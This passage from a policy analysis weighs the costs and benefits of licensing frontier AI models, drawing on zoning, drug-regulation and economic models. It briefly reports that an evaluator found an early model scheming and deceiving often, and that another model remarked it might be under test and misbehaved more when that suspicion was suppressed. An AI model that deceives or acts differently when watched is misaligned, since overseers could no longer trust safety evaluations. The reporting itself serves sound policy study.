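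Even perfect enforcement at the border would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a data center in another country and using them over the internet. Washington has tightened its controls on such data centers since mid-November. Chinese open-weight models have stayed close to the best American models. They might be closer still if their developers could buy every chip they wanted, but no one has a reliable estimate of how much closer.

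## Whether the safety gains justify the costs

The model reviews and chip controls have probably improved safety, but nobody has measured by how much. A license is justified only if the safety it adds to these measures, and to the tests developers already run voluntarily, outweighs its drawbacks. It could add safety by exposing a dangerous ability before release, holding a model back while defenses improve, or making developers more careful from the start. There is some evidence that testing and delay work, but almost none on whether a license would make developers more careful.

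### What testing before release has changed

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out a serious danger, so it released the model with stronger filters and tighter security than earlier models had. An outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version that did better in the company's own tests.

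Testing has also delayed releases. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests. Before the company published the weights in August, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this copy fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability.

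In each case, the company chose to test and then made the decision itself. A license would improve safety most where a developer wouldn't otherwise test, or would ignore the results. For example, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish, and produced one only in August. But nobody has shown that waiting for the report would have prevented serious harm.

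Drug regulation offers a clearer case of delay preventing harm. *Certified Safe* cites Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who rejected the application to sell thalidomide. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug caused birth defects. It caused 17 abnormal births in the United States and thousands elsewhere. But Americans were safer partly because other countries had used the drug first, and a dangerous AI model released abroad could still harm Americans.

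A license might also make developers more careful, because failing a test would cost them months of revenue. A company with a 10 percent chance of losing $1 billion this way should be willing to spend up to $100 million to avoid it. But it could spend that money on making the model look safer without making it safer.

### What the tests miss

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model might also behave differently in tests, even if no one intended it to. In automated safety tests in 2025, about 13 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a remark that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more in some of the tests.

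Rare failures are hard to find in testing even if the model behaves normally. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3 percent (the usual upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials). At 100 million uses a day, that rate would produce 300,000 failures a day.

Testers can also run out of time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but its staff discovered only after the launch that an attacker could take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed the problem within a business day, which it couldn't have done if the weights had been public.

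Tests will also stop some safe models. Suppose 2 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. On average, it will stop 1.6 dangerous models, miss 0.4 and delay about five safe ones. The test prevents more harm than it causes if a dangerous release does more than about three times as much damage as a mistaken delay.

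### What a three-month head start is worth

American licensing can't stop a developer in another country from publishing the weights of a similar model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap may be wider for some dangerous abilities, and Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

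The value of those months depends on how quickly defenders can use them. If the owners of vulnerable software fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, about 35 percent will remain after three months and about 13 percent after six. But defenders can fix only the flaws they know about, so a regulator that kept a model from everyone, including defenders, would waste much of the head start. Three months would help much less against a biological weapon, because a new vaccine usually takes longer than that to develop, test and distribute.

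Licensing could also change the gap. Some developers of open-weight models train them on the outputs of American models, so delaying an American release might delay their models too. But if foreign developers kept their present pace, a three-month delay would let them catch up with the American leaders. Customers could then switch to models that no American official had tested.

### Measuring benefits as well as costs

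Most of the land-use research measures the cost of limits on building. *Land Use Regulation and Welfare* (Turner, Haughwout and van der Klaauw, 2014) also measures their value to neighbors, separating it from the cost to the plot's owner and from the effect of making land for development scarcer.

Turner and colleagues explained the method in a 2011 draft. Suppose land just inside a strict town sells for $80 a square foot, and land just across the border in a lenient town sells for $100. Both plots have the same surroundings, so the $20 gap is what the strict rules cost an owner. Now suppose land farther inside the strict town sells for $85. Its owner faces the same rules as the owner of the $80 land, but all of the neighbors face them too, instead of only half. If regulating the other half of the neighbors adds $5 to the land's value, regulating all of them adds about $10. The strict rules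 therefore cost an owner $20 and add $10, a net loss of $10 a square foot.

In the published study by Turner and colleagues, a one-standard-deviation increase in regulation lowered land values by about a third through the costs it imposed on owners. The benefit to neighbors was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a benefit large enough to offset the costs. They conclude that regulation does large net harm near municipal borders.

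Their method can miss region-wide benefits, such as lighter traffic, because plots on both sides of a border share them. The economists Paul Cheshire and Stephen Sheppard included some wider benefits in a 2002 study of Reading, England. They found that residents highly valued open space and limits on industry, but that modestly loosening the rules would still bring a net gain worth about 2 percent of household income.

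Benefits that cross state lines would be a much bigger problem in a study of AI. If one state licensed models and its neighbor didn't, researchers could compare the costs to companies, but a dangerous model from either state could harm people in both. The comparison would show a cost and no benefit, even if the license had prevented a disaster. Researchers might measure the effect on common harms, such as ransomware attacks, by tracking them over time, but for rare catastrophes they have to rely on risk modeling.

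### How economists model the trade-off

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting in return for faster economic growth. In the 2023 working-paper version, Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 or 2 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones made up these risks to illustrate the argument. In the model, society should keep using AI as long as

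δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for an average American today. At a risk of 1 percent, the cost is equivalent to 6 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so AI is worth using. At 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and society should stop at once.

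As people get richer, v rises, so the risk eventually stops being worthwhile. How soon depends on how much people value extra consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, then at a 1 percent yearly risk they should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If extra consumption loses its value faster, which is another common assumption, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent.

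Medical progress raises the acceptable risk more than wealth does. In a second version of the model, where the risk comes all at once, society should accept a risk of up to 5 percent under the more cautious assumption about consumption. If AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the limit rises to 29 percent.

A high limit doesn't justify skipping a useful test. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be reduced. If AI would save the lives of 0.5 percent of the population each year, a month's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.04 percent. If every death counts equally, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.04 percentage points.

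*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) argues for adopting a risky technology gradually, because society can learn about the danger over time and some industries may be unable to abandon the technology once they have adopted it. Suppose people think there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and that if it is, it would arrive at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster, they should lower their estimate from 20 percent to about 8 percent, and more industries can adopt the technology. The paper also assumes that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so when the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly.

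Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage it causes. This supports regulation, but not necessarily licensing models. They would tax each industry according to its danger or, if that were impossible, ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk had fallen. They assume that people learn about the technology equally fast no matter how few industries use it. If people learn mainly by using it, they will learn less while they wait.

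Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend something closer to a license. The regulator decides whether a model can go straight to the public or needs a controlled trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find a tax less effective, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. The case for this approach depends on the trials revealing the danger, which current tests do only in part.

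Delay also helps only if developers use the time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that slowing development leaves people exposed to existing models for longer, unless safety research makes those models less dangerous. Gan starts from an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of humans permanently losing control of AI. In one scenario, a lab puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development. This lowers the risk to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

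At the research productivity Gan assumes, a lab that uses all its computing power for safety halves the danger every 2.9 months. At that rate, a 90-day wait would halve the danger, and a 30-day review would cut it by about a fifth. The gain would be smaller if the lab spent the review training its next model. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep the danger within the scenario's limit without delaying development by more than a year.

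### A break-even calculation

If licensing costs C dollars a year and a catastrophe would cost L dollars, licensing justifies its cost only if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least C / L. If C is $10 billion and L is $10 trillion, the reduction must be at least 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, which is typical of US government agencies. At that value, a loss of $10 trillion is equivalent to a million deaths.

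| Yearly cost of licensing | Cost of the catastrophe | Required cut in yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | 0.01 percentage points |
| $100 billion | $10 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 billion | $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 billion | $100 trillion | 0.01 percentage points |

The starting risk matters too, because a license can't remove more risk than there is. If licensing costs $10 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, licensing must prevent one catastrophe in ten to justify its cost when the risk is 1 percent a year, and all of them when the risk is 0.1 percent. At 0.05 percent, even preventing every catastrophe wouldn't cover the cost.

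A license is even harder to justify if open-weight models soon match the ability it restricts. Suppose a new ability adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe over a year, spread evenly across the months. A license that blocked it completely would easily justify its costs. But if a foreign open-weight model had the same ability three months later, the license would remove only a quarter of the added risk, or 0.05 points. That reduction wouldn't justify the costs unless defenders used the three months to make the ability less dangerous.

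The paperwork would cost far less than $10 billion. Even 74 applications a year, at $5 million each, would come to only $370 million. Delay could cost much more. If each year's new models add $100 billion a year to what users gain from AI, delaying them by a month would cost $8.3 billion. Slower economic growth would cost even more. Lowering US growth by 0.1 percentage points for one year would leave a $30 trillion economy $30 billion smaller, and the loss would recur every year until the economy caught up.

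The cost of the catastrophe is even more uncertain. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. To justify a cost of $10 billion a year, licensing would need to cut the yearly probability of extinction by only about 3 in a million. Jones's 2025 baseline is a 1 percent risk over ten years, or about 0.1 percent a year, so licensing would need to remove about 1/340 of that risk.

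Jones calculates that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI would be justified under most of the assumptions considered. In the United States, that is about $300 billion, or 30 times the assumed cost of licensing. But Jones also had to assume how effective the spending would be, and in the baseline it can remove at most half of the risk. The spending is not justified if the risk is low and the spending does little to reduce it. Nobody could detect whether a license had lowered the chance of extinction by 3 in a million or raised it by the same amount.

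### Dangers that a license could add

Licensing could raise some risks by reducing the number of developers. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that decades of experience in computer security suggest it is better to deal with flaws openly than to rely on secrecy. A license that limited models to a few companies would leave fewer outsiders able to look for flaws.

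Concentration matters more when fewer developers remain. Suppose each company's models have an independent 2 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. With one company, the chance that every customer loses service at once is 2 percent. With four, it is less than one in a million, so going from five companies to four would hardly matter. Real failures aren't independent, because companies use similar methods and often the same suppliers, but that problem exists with five companies too.

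The greater danger may be political. Amodei warns that powerful AI could let someone seize power by surprise. Human soldiers might refuse an unlawful order, but a fully automated drone army could carry it out. Officials could use licensing to watch the few companies that could help with such a plan, but a government planning to seize power could also use licensing to keep the best models away from everyone else.

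These added risks belong in the break-even calculation. If a license lowers the risk of catastrophe from misuse by 0.15 percentage points but raises the risk from concentrated power by 0.05 points, the net reduction is 0.1 points, just enough to cover the cost in the first example. If the license raises the second risk by more than that, it isn't worth having.

### Who pays and who benefits

Licensing would raise prices for users and delay their access to new services. If customers spend $200 billion a year on AI and licensing raises prices by 8 percent, as in the model where one of five companies leaves, they would pay up to $16 billion more a year for the same services. Much of that money would go to the remaining companies, so society as a whole would not lose it. The break-even calculation should count only what society loses, such as staff time spent on compliance and services that customers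 give up.

Incumbents might earn back their compliance costs if a rival left the market, but entrants would have less revenue to cover theirs. Any safety gain would go mostly to the public because, as *Certified Safe* notes, the rewards of frontier AI are concentrated while the risks are widely spread.

Other countries would get most of the protection if the danger were worldwide. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so a disaster that killed a million people evenly across the world would kill about 41,000 Americans. If Congress counted only American lives, at $10 million each, the loss would be about $410 billion. A $10 billion license would then need to cut the yearly probability of disaster by 2.4 percentage points to break even, instead of 0.1 if Congress counted everyone's lives. Congress might therefore reject a license whose worldwide benefits exceed its cost.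 People abroad would also wait longer for American models.

People also differ in how much risk they should want to take. In Jones's models, extra consumption is worth most to the poor, so they have more reason to accept the risks of AI if it could make everyone richer. A cautious licensing policy might therefore suit wealthy Americans better than people in poor countries, who would have no vote on it. But this assumes that poor people would share in the gains, which isn't guaranteed.

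Later generations have the most to lose from extinction. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on this, because that reasoning would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

Giving the future more weight doesn't always favor caution, either. In one scenario in Jones's 2023 paper, where AI brings unlimited wealth, giving later years more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7 percent to 3 percent if wealth is the only gain. If AI also halves the death rate, the added weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer. Few people would accept a 91 percent risk of extinction, which is a good reason to distrust how the model adds up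 lives.

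## License designs that limit rents and capture

A license that costs less needs to prevent less harm to be worthwhile, and lawmakers control much of that cost through the license's design. Several governments have made building permits easier to get without abolishing them, which provides some evidence about which designs work.

### What Auckland changed

Until 2016, about 95 percent of the residential land in Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, had zoning rules much like those for a single detached house. The city then allowed larger buildings and more homes on about three-quarters of its residential land. Permits for new homes rose from about 9,200 in 2015 to 21,000 in 2022.

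*The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland* (Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips, 2023) compares upzoned areas with the rest of the city to estimate how much of this rise the reform caused. Some builders had probably just moved to the upzoned areas, so the paper extends the earlier trend elsewhere in the city as a straight line and subtracts any shortfall below it from the upzoned areas' gain. It concludes that the reform added 21,808 permitted homes in five years, about 4 percent of the city's housing.

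In Fresh Economic Thinking's *The Auckland myth*, Murray and Helm argue that a curve fits the earlier trend better, and that using one cuts the estimate to about 4,500. They add that the study left out permits from an earlier program, and that Wellington had a similar boom without upzoning. In *Dispelling myths*, Donovan and Maltman (2024) reply that the result holds when the missing permits are included, and that Murray and Helm wrongly counted all of them as belonging to upzoned areas. Donovan and Maltman leave Wellington out of their own comparison because its zoning changed during the period.

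Murray and Helm are right that the estimate depends heavily on the trend line, but a later study doesn't rely on one. In *Can zoning reform increase housing construction?*, Greenaway-McGrevy (2025) compared Auckland with a weighted average of other New Zealand regions whose permits had followed a similar path before the reform. Auckland issued 112,300 permits in the seven years after the reform, about 52,200 more than predicted from this comparison. The evidence that the reform led to more building is strong, but the size of the effect is still uncertain because no other region is much like Auckland and Greenaway-McGrevy worked on both estimates.

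Smaller zoning reforms have done less. In Zurich, a 10 percent increase in permitted building capacity added only 1.2 percent to the housing supply after five years. One likely reason is that when a city allows denser building on only a few streets, the owners there hold a scarce right and can charge builders for it. Allowing it across most of the city makes the right common. An AI regulator that waived its rules for a few favored start-ups would similarly give them a rent, whereas a faster procedure open to every applicant would not.

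Political changes also helped, beginning with Parliament's merger of Auckland's seven local councils in 2010. In *Causes and Consequences of Zoning Reform in Auckland*, Greenaway-McGrevy (2024) argues that a single council had to weigh the whole city's need for homes against each neighborhood's objections. An independent panel then held public hearings for two years before recommending the final rules, and in exchange the public's rights to appeal were limited. Lawmakers could make the same trade for AI by debating the tests at length with start-ups and safety groups, so that little is left to dispute in each application. The risk is that people will think of some good objections only once a particular model exists.

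### Approval by right

A Los Angeles program that began in 2017 let many apartment projects near public transport win approval "by right", without case-by-case review. *By Transit, By-Right* (Manville, Gray and Phillips, 2022) reports that the median by-right project in the program was approved in 434 days, compared with 731 days for the median project outside it that needed case-by-case approval. The difference was still 35 percent after adjusting for size, neighborhood and other features. By-right approval times also varied less. The program's projects reserved a larger share of homes for low-income households, so the city didn't have to ask for less in order to approve projects faster.

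Approval by right for AI would mean publishing the tests and passing scores, and requiring officials to license any model that passes. A start-up could then judge its chances before paying for a training run, which it can't do under the unpublished White House framework. Officials would also have fewer favors to sell. But they would have to license a model even if they suspected a danger the tests had missed, and developers might train models to pass the tests. Regulators could make that harder by publishing the subjects and passing scores but not the questions.

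Officials would also need some power to stop a model that had passed. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the July FRONTIER text would have required each emergency order to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary to lift it once the developer met them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026) suggests a looser restraint borrowed from bank regulation. Officials would publish an index of how fast AI capabilities were growing and explain their decisions by reference to it, but they would not have to follow it. An official who wanted to favor an incumbent would at least have to give a public reason.

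### Deadlines and what happens when officials miss them

In 2025, California gave cities 60 days to approve or reject eligible by-right housing projects (Holland & Knight, 2025). Deadlines help entrants most, because they are least able to wait. But a deadline works only if missing it has consequences, and the simplest consequence, automatic approval, would be risky for AI because any model that staff didn't have time to examine would go on sale. A developer could exploit this by applying when the agency was busiest.

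Under America's 1938 drug law, a new drug could be sold unless officials objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. An official could use the same method to delay a start-up's licence until the company ran out of money. For some building permits, California gives officials 15 days to decide whether an application is complete, according to the law firm Allen Matkins. An AI law could set a similar deadline, but let officials pause the review period if a test revealed a new danger.

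Even a deadline without automatic approval can reduce safety. In 1992, Congress set review deadlines for the FDA and tied them to drug-company fees that pay for its staff. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. An urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later getting the FDA's most severe warning, and 6.9 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons.

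Carpenter and colleagues got similar results when they compared these drugs with ones approved after the same length of review before 1992. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because difficult drugs take longer to review and are riskier. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the FDA had found errors in an earlier study by Carpenter, who corrected the figures and stood by the conclusion. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found a similar pattern without formal deadlines. Approvals surged each December, and the drugs approved then had more harmful effects.

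A safer rule would penalize the agency for lateness without automatically approving the model. It could require the agency to refund the fee or pay a licensed private verifier to finish the tests. California's Residential Private Permitting Review Act similarly lets owners of small housing projects hire a qualified private checker when the city is slow.

### Appeals and the regulator's independence

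A rejected applicant needs a way to appeal, ideally to a technical panel independent of the licensing agency. Appeals by outside groups can cause harmful delays. Lee bribed Huizar because one was delaying a building, and an AI company could fund a group to challenge a rival's license. The law could let anyone submit evidence of danger but keep an approved model on sale unless the panel suspended it. A dangerous model might then do harm before the panel acted.

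States can also overrule local refusals to allow new housing. Holland & Knight's *California's 2026 Housing Laws* (2025) describes higher penalties for cities that violate state housing laws. The usual argument for overruling a town is that its refusal harms people who can't move there. With AI, a state that approves a dangerous model puts everyone else at risk. This supports national or international AI rules that guard against easy approvals as well as unfair refusals.

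Rules like these help less if officials hope to work for the companies they judge. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Federal law bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. A similar ban covering every frontier developer could deter the experts an AI agency needs most, because few other employers want their skills. A ban covering only companies whose applications an official had handled would deter fewer of them.

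Mehta would let lab employees serve in rotation on the expert groups that respond to reported dangers, but would require them to step aside in some cases. In licensing, they would have to step aside from more than their own lab's applications, because they could also help their lab by voting against a rival. Mehta would also give more credit for independent testing when the testers have better access to the model. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access counts as much as five hours through the public interface, which would give developers a reason to grant outsiders fuller access.

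### Fees, auctions and tradable permits

License fees can pay for reviewers, but critics say such fees have made the FDA too dependent on drug companies, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Missing its deadlines could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars. Congress could instead put AI license fees into the general budget and fund the regulator separately, though it might then give the regulator too little money.

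A flat fee can also hurt competition. In the earlier model of an AI market, a standard that costs each company 20 leaves five companies with a profit of 7.8 each. A license fee of 10 would drive one of them out, and the other four would earn 76 each after paying the fee. Under a quota of three, each company nets 250, so a fee of 200 would take most of the rent without driving any company out or changing the price. High flat fees therefore make sense only when permits are scarce. Otherwise, the fee should depend on a company's revenue.

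With an auction, officials don't have to guess the rent. Companies would bid up to 250 a year for each of the three permits, so the public could collect 750. Customers would still pay 40, because an auction changes only who gets the rent. Since the richest company isn't necessarily the most careful, bidders would have to pass the safety tests first.

An auction could help an incumbent shut out an entrant. Suppose two companies hold permits and a third permit is for sale. An entrant would bid up to 250. An incumbent that bought the permit and left it unused would earn 561 instead of 250, before paying for the permit, so it could outbid the entrant. Customers would then pay a price of 46.7 instead of 40. The same could happen if holders could sell permits to each other. A limit of one permit per company would prevent this.

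Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances for the computing that companies use to run models for customers. Their aim is to save energy and help smaller companies, and they would leave training uncapped to avoid harming research. Each company would get free allowances according to the formula

A = O × B × C

where O is how much computing it does, B is a benchmark for the energy used per operation, and C is an adjustment that officials set for each company. A company that used less energy than the benchmark could sell its spare allowances.

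Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company will use less computing if it can sell what it saves. In their model, it uses

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

where a is the cost of an operation, b is the price of an allowance for it, and k describes how performance improves with computing. If k and a are both 1, a price of 3 cuts the company's computing in half.

The proof assumes each company's allowance is fixed, but under the proposed formula, a company that computes more gets more allowances, which weakens the incentive to save. The formula also favors large companies, because a company with 100 times the computing and the same efficiency has 100 times as many allowances to sell. Companies would have a reason to lobby over the adjustment C. And since the scheme doesn't test what a model can do, it couldn't replace a safety license.

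### Helping entrants

Corrigan (2025) argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that large technology companies already have an advantage because they control much of the computing power, data, models and distribution that start-ups need. Free safety testing would be a cheap way to avoid adding to that advantage. Testing for ten applications at $5 million each would cost the public $50 million, while chip time for ten training runs of 10^26 operations would cost about $1.4 billion. Public computing power could also help more companies build dangerous models, so the government should demand strong security in return.

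Regulators could also require leading companies to share safety methods. Corrigan describes a 1956 antitrust settlement that made AT&T license its patents for free, which led to a 15 percent increase in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications. If an AI license required the leaders to share their filters and monitoring tools, an entrant could meet the standard without developing its own tools. Attackers might learn how to evade shared tools, so the regulator should distribute them confidentially.

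### Thresholds and expiry dates

Companies will lobby over every change to a compute threshold, and an incumbent would gain from a threshold just low enough to cover a challenger. If officials could only raise the threshold, as in the July FRONTIER text, they couldn't lower it to help the incumbent, but they also couldn't lower it to cover dangerous smaller models. Tying the threshold to the largest training run by a fixed formula would leave officials fewer decisions for companies to lobby over.

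Expiry dates lower the value of a license, so its holder has less reason to defend it. The $400,000 boat permit would be worth about $87,000 if it lasted five years. Expiry dates have this effect only if holders can't count on renewal.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, but it can also remove protection by accident. In July 2023, Congress let the security program for high-risk chemical plants lapse, and inspectors lost their authority. Congress could reduce this danger in an AI law by putting an expiry date on any limit on the number of permits, but not on the safety tests.

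### An application from a new company

Suppose a start-up called Larch has trained its first model above the threshold. It has $60 million left and spends $10 million a month. The table shows how long it might wait under two versions of the license.

| Step | Days without safeguards | Days with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the application is complete | 45 | 15 |
| Waiting for testers | 40 | 10 |
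| Testing | 30 | 30 |
| Decision | 60 | 15 |
| Appeal by a group that a rival funds | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 235 | 70 |

Without safeguards, officials ask Larch for more documents twice, while an incumbent that had applied before would know what they wanted. The safeguards require officials to send one complete list of the documents they need within 15 days.

Larch then waits behind an incumbent's applications for three minor updates. If the agency reserved some testing time for first-time applicants, the incumbent couldn't take up the whole schedule.

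Larch's model passes every test. Under a discretionary license, an official could still hesitate to approve it because Larch has only a small team to monitor users, even if an incumbent's model with the same scores won approval. Under approval by right, the official would have to issue the license or point to a written requirement that Larch hadn't met. If monitoring matters to safety, the written requirements should include a minimum level of monitoring.

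After approval, a group with funding from the incumbent appeals the decision. If the appeal suspends the license, Larch runs out of money on day 180, five days into the appeal. With safeguards, Larch keeps selling unless the panel finds evidence of danger, and the whole process costs it about $23 million.

Shortening the time for a decision is the riskiest of these cuts, given what happened near the FDA's deadlines. But none of the 165 days cut comes from testing. If officials doubled the testing time to 60 days, Larch could still release its model after 100 days, with about $27 million left.
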